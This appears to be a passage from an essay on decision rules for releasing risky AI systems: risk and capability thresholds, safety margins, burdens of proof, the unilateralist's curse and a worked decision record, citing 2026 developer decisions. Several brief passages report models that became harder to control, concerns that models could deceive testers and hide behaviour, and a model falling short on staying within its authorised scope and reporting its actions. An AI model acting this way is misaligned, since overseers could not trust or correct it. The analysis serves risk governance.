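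The weights are just as easy to adjust. Once everyone knows that the choice changes when forecast C's weight reaches about 20%, a team that gives C 22% will come under pressure to reconsider that a team giving it 18% won't face. The team may sincerely believe its revised weight, and nobody could show that it was wrong.

### When the forecaster gains from the release

This matters more when the organisation that estimates the risk also profits from the release. Suppose the developer would receive all the benefits in the example but bear only a tenth of the losses from an accident, with the rest falling on strangers. Its break-even probability between full and limited release would then be 60/900, or about 0.067, instead of 0.0067. Full release would be the more profitable option even if forecast C were certain to be right. The developer therefore has a reason to want a low estimate, whatever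 its staff believe.

Schedules can have a similar effect. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which reprints a New York Times report, two employees emailed OpenAI's executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The attack on Hugging Face came months later. A spokesperson said the company took all such concerns seriously.

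A developer can reduce the temptation by writing down its rule before anyone sees the results. The document should also state who will supply the weights, how the developer will pool them, which forecasts count and how it will interpret each test result. The rule may still turn out to fit the case badly. If so, the developer could change it and publish what the old rule would have recommended alongside what the new one recommends.

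### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The most common rule of this kind is a threshold. A risk threshold is a stated probability of a given harm above which a developer won't deploy a system. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, that triggers safeguards or a halt.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gave the first full account of how risk thresholds and capability thresholds fit together. They think risk thresholds are better in principle, because harm depends not only on what a system can do but also on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. But they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions, because testers can measure an ability much more reliably than anyone can estimate a risk.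 A company would first set a risk threshold, then work out what level of ability would push the risk above it, and use that level as the capability threshold.

Suppose the developer sets its risk threshold at 0.005 and thinks there is a one in ten chance that a determined attacker will get past its safeguards. The risk reaches the threshold if such an attacker would then cause a severe accident 5% of the time, since 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If experts judge that attackers would reach that 5% rate once the system can solve half of a set of test tasks, solving half the tasks becomes the capability threshold. If the chance of getting past the safeguards were three in ten, a rate of about 1.7% would be enough to reach the risk threshold, so the capability threshold would be lower. The capability threshold still depends on disputed judgements, but people made them before they knew how this system would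 score.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They also warn that it gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. In the invented example, the developer could do this just by choosing how to pool the teams' weights. With a limit of 0.0067, the system passes if the developer pools them geometrically (0.0055) and fails if it averages them (0.00735). Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, that companies bring in outside assessors, and that different people estimate different steps on the path to harm. Someone who estimates only one step, such as how easily an attacker could obtain a dangerous microbe, would find it hard to steer the total.

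Because risk estimates are so unreliable, one recommendation is to use thresholds to inform decisions but not to settle them. For instance, crossing a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator. This is sensible, but the more freedom a company keeps to depart from its threshold, the less the threshold protects against reasoning backwards from the desired answer.

AI developers still rely mostly on capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers have begun to explore structured ways of using safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk.

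OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out in advance both the rule and who applies it. It covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them. OpenAI defines both levels by what a model can do, without stating a probability of harm. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board provides oversight.

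A capability threshold wouldn't settle the dispute between the developer's two teams, because they could agree on what the system can do and still disagree about whether the safeguards will hold or whether the tests reliably show how it will behave in use. Under OpenAI's framework, that dispute would come up when the senior staff judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

### Aviation's one in a billion

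Older industries have numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between limits like these, many regulators expect operators to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

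An AI developer can't adopt the aviation figure of one in a billion without adjusting it for the number of uses. Applied to each use, that limit would allow a 63% chance of at least one accident over a release of a billion uses. To keep the accident probability for the whole release below 0.0067, the limit per use would have to be about 150 times stricter.

The developer also couldn't show that it had met such a limit. Aircraft makers can test individual parts and count failures over very many flights. A safety argument with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, like the one considered earlier, can't support a claim that the risk is anywhere near as low as one in a billion.

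Other industries' limits also differ widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators are deliberately stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills ten people and one in a billion for one that kills a thousand, so the limit allows only a hundredth as many expected deaths from the larger accident. A developer that maximised expected value and counted only deaths would give the same weight to each expected death, whatever the size of the accident.

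### What a threshold leaves out

A single limit on accident probability for all systems ignores how useful each one is. Suppose the limit is 0.005 and an accident would do 10,000 units of harm. A trivial product worth 10 units with an accident probability of 0.004 passes, although its expected value is 10 − 40 = −30. A medical system worth 1,000 units with an accident probability of 0.02 fails, although its expected value is 1,000 − 200 = 800. Koessler and colleagues say regulators should weigh the benefits when they set the limit. That works if the limit covers similar systems. If the regulator has to set a new limit for each system at its break-even probability, it is doing an expected-value calculation every time and could state the rule in those terms.

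A simple limit also doesn't reflect how reliable the estimate is. An accident probability of 0.004 might come from years of failure records that support a range of 0.003 to 0.005, or it might be an average of forecasts that run from 0.0001 to 0.03. Either estimate would pass a limit of 0.005. One remedy, which Hill's approach would allow, is to include the required confidence in the limit, as in "below 0.005, with high confidence". A cruder remedy is to require that the estimate fall well below the limit.

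The European Union has chosen a version of this second remedy. Under the Code of Practice for the EU AI Act, a company must explain in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and it may add estimates of the risk. It must apply these criteria with a safety margin for errors in its assessment, later improvements in the model's abilities, and safeguards that work less well than expected. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. OpenAI has a separate document for models that the Act covers, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

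The Code doesn't fix the size of the margin, and the size can decide the outcome. If the developer divides its limit of 0.0067 by three, the new limit is 0.0022. Both pooled estimates fail under it, so the choice of pooling formula no longer matters. The optimistic team's estimate of 0.00207 barely passes, and would fail if the developer divided by ten. A factor of ten may be reasonable, because in one set of trials, 14% of Jones and colleagues' predictions of rare bad answers were wrong by more than that.

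### Company decisions in 2026

Several decisions AI companies made in 2026 follow recognisable rules, even where the companies didn't describe them that way. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI didn't say how likely this was. It acted because the evidence didn't exclude the possibility, which is called plausibility in Dempster–Shafer theory.

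OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It continued some work on Astra under the strictest controls but delayed much of the work until it had better ones. New monitoring systems used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they monitored.

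A developer that acts on plausibility alone treats a remote possibility like a strong one. This is easier to defend when the precaution gives up little benefit. In the invented example, adding safeguards to a full release gives up 10 units of benefit and prevents four fifths of accidents, which is worthwhile if the accident probability is above 0.00125. Limited release gives up 60 units and is better than an ordinary full release only if the probability is above 0.0067. Being unable to rule out an accident is therefore a fairly good reason to add safeguards, but a weaker reason to withhold a system indefinitely.

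On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. It began releasing Astra two days later. The halt in its framework was always conditional on safeguards, but OpenAI both specified the safeguards and judged them good enough. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in the August post, when it already thought Astra might be there, it still described the update as future work.

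Anthropic made a comparable choice about biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but hadn't crossed the company's highest biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. It applied safeguards anyway. A company that waits until it is certain a model has crossed a threshold will act too late whenever its tests underestimate the model.

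Anthropic once committed to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's means of controlling it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February. Under the new policy, whether Anthropic pauses depends on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones.

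Forecast E, in which a rival responds to a delay by releasing a less safe system, has the same structure. If the value of holding falls from 0 to −100, the accident probability below which limited release is better than holding rises from 0.04 to 0.14. This argument for release is valid if the rival would behave that way. But Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies all reason like this, each could act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. OpenAI has a narrower exception, which lets it relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

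In late September, OpenAI withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting with difficult tasks. The model had become better at persisting, but OpenAI treated staying within scope as a minimum threshold, so the improvement couldn't make up for the shortfall as it could have in an expected-value calculation.

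By then OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the training method in which a model earns rewards for its results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says the company contains models during research, tests and closely monitors those its staff use, and guards against misuse after public release.

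These requirements didn't end the argument. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises a 24 November Axios report on internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen people who knew about them. Staff said that some unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests and might never be released. The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the companies and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company announced a general halt, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the report.

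Inc. Russia, which also covered the report, writes that some researchers expected technical solutions to keep new models under control, while others feared that models cleverer than people could deceive their testers and hide unwanted behaviour. This disagreement resembles the invented dispute over forecast C. Outsiders can't judge who is right because the companies keep the details of these models secret.

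Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk. The invented example should be corrected for this, because it values holding the system back at exactly 0. A developer that withholds a system from the public but lets its own staff use it should estimate the accident probability for that option too.

### Who has to prove what

Often the evidence doesn't settle whether a system's risk is above or below a limit. The result then depends on the burden of proof, which determines who loses if neither side can prove its case. Suppose the evidence only narrows the probability of an accident to between 0.0021 and 0.0126, and the limit for full release is 0.0067. The developer may release the system in full if critics have to show that the risk is above the limit, but not if the developer has to show that it is below.

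| Rule | Who has to show what | If the evidence is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Nobody in particular | The starting weights decide |
| Maxmin | Supporters of release must exclude the worst forecasts | The option with the best worst case |
| Release unless the risk is above the limit | Critics must show danger | Release |
| Release only if the risk is below the limit | The developer must show safety | No release |
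| OpenAI on Astra in August | The developer must rule out the capability | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy on pausing | Supporters of a pause must show a significant lead | No clear duty to pause |
| OpenAI's exception for rivals | OpenAI must confirm what the rival did | The safeguards stay |

OpenAI also applies a burden of proof on a much smaller scale. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The rule suits that setting because staff have to resolve alarms quickly and a pause does little harm.

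A clean test record is one of the most common cases where the evidence doesn't settle whether a system is safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. A rule that puts the burden of proof on critics would still allow release on such a record.

Whoever assigns the burden of proof should compare the losses from the two mistakes. If the developer releases the system in full and C is right, it loses 210 units compared with the best option. If it chooses limited release and A is right, it loses about 59. On those figures, the burden belongs with the people who want full release. Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden there in every case, however the losses compare.

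The developer must also be able to meet the burden of proof. Counting accidents in a trial smaller than the full release cannot by itself show that the full release is safe enough, so a regulator who demanded that proof would in effect be banning the system. It would be more honest for the regulator to announce a ban or say which weaker evidence would be enough.

### The unilateralist's curse

The discussion so far has been about one developer deciding alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when several parties can act independently. In one of its examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so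 the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

Suppose five developers could each release a similar system, and the true value of a release to the world is −1 unit. Each developer makes its own estimate of this value, which is right on average but has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. It releases the system if its estimate is above 0, which requires an error greater than 1 and happens with probability 0.16. The probability that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or 0.42, so at least one of them releases the system with probability 0.58, even if none of them is careless or greedy.

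Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue. The two companies had different models and information, so both may have been right. But whenever developers disagree about the same danger, the more confident one determines how much risk the public faces.

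Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that the developers could share their evidence and reasoning, defer to a vote or an authority, or each require a higher estimate before releasing, to allow for being the most optimistic of the group. The table shows how such rules perform with the same five developers, including when the true value of a release is +1.

| Rule | Chance of release if it is worth −1 | Chance of release if it is worth +1 |
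|---|---|---|
| One developer exists and decides alone | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Any of the five may release | 0.58 | Over 0.99 |
| Any may release, but only if its estimate is above 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| At least three must favour release | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| The average of the five estimates must be above 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| All five must favour release | Under 0.001 | 0.42 |

Averaging the estimates works best, but it requires competitors to reveal confidential test results to one another or to someone they all trust. A vote requires less information, but every developer has to accept the result, and an agreement between rivals to delay products may break competition law. Demanding a higher estimate requires no agreement, but a developer that follows this rule loses business to those that don't. In the last row, the curse is reversed, and a single pessimist can block a good release.

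These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. If they all rely on the same misleading tests, as forecast C suggests they might, they will tend to be wrong together, and five votes will be little more reliable than one. A shared financial interest causes a similar problem. If the prospect of profit led each developer to overestimate the value of release by half a unit, a majority would approve the harmful release 17% of the time instead of 3%.

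The curse can also occur inside one company. A manager who asks five teams for an assessment and acts on the most favourable one has the same 58% chance of approving a harmful release, which is another reason to name the forecasters before they report.

### Who should apply the rule

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits, because the public bears much of the harm and companies have weaker incentives to protect it. But the necessary information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

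Regulators have distorted incentives too. People blame them for accidents but seldom for useful products that never appeared. A regulator that counted all the harm in the example but only a tenth of the benefits would choose limited release using the optimistic team's weights and would hold the system back using the cautious team's. Each choice is one step more cautious than that team's own recommendation.

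The US government has already tried a form of control over releases. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while officials worked out how to test new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed but objected to making this the normal process. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports its argument that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. This is a real drawback, and officials who improvise the terms of each release are also choosing the rule after they have seen the system.

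The largest developers could also agree on limits among themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that they settle in advance on a level of ability beyond which further progress would require additional safety guarantees. According to Inc. Russia, no binding agreement of this kind covers the whole industry.

A regulator could reasonably set the limit, the margin and the burden of proof, while outside assessors supply the forecasts and weights, and the developer provides the test results and runs the system. This would take longer and cost more, and the assessors would need access to information the developer would rather keep secret. They would also need protection from losing future work if they gave an unwelcome answer.

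### A decision record

Whoever decides should leave a record that a critic could use to find the exact point of disagreement. It should include dissenters' numbers as well as their votes. The developer should record the options, forecasts, rule and burden of proof before testing starts, and add the weights before anyone calculates what they imply. The forecasters should state any personal stake in the release.

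Here is a completed record for the invented system.

| Entry | The developer's record |
|---|---|
| Options | Full release (worth 100), limited release (40), holding (0, assuming that staff don't use the system either) |
| Cost of an accident | 10,000 units, mostly borne by people outside the company |
| Forecasts | A, B and C, with accident probabilities of 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.03 under full release and a tenth of those under limited release |
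| Forecasts left out | D, until someone observes copies of the system interacting dangerously |
| Whose weights | Optimistic team: 0.70, 0.25, 0.05. Cautious team: 0.30, 0.30, 0.40. Neither team's pay depends on the release |
| Rule | Maxmin across the two teams' range, fixed before testing |
| Burden of proof | On anyone who wants wider access than the rule allows |
| Break-even points | Full or limited release: accident probability of 0.0067, or a weight on C of about a fifth. Limited release or holding: 0.04 |
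| Decision | Limited release |
| Dissent | The optimistic team prefers full release and estimates that the decision gives up 41.4 units |
| What would widen access | No unfamiliar actions in 3,000 checked uses |
| What would end access | Good evidence for D, or evidence that limited release isn't much safer than full release and that C is probably right |
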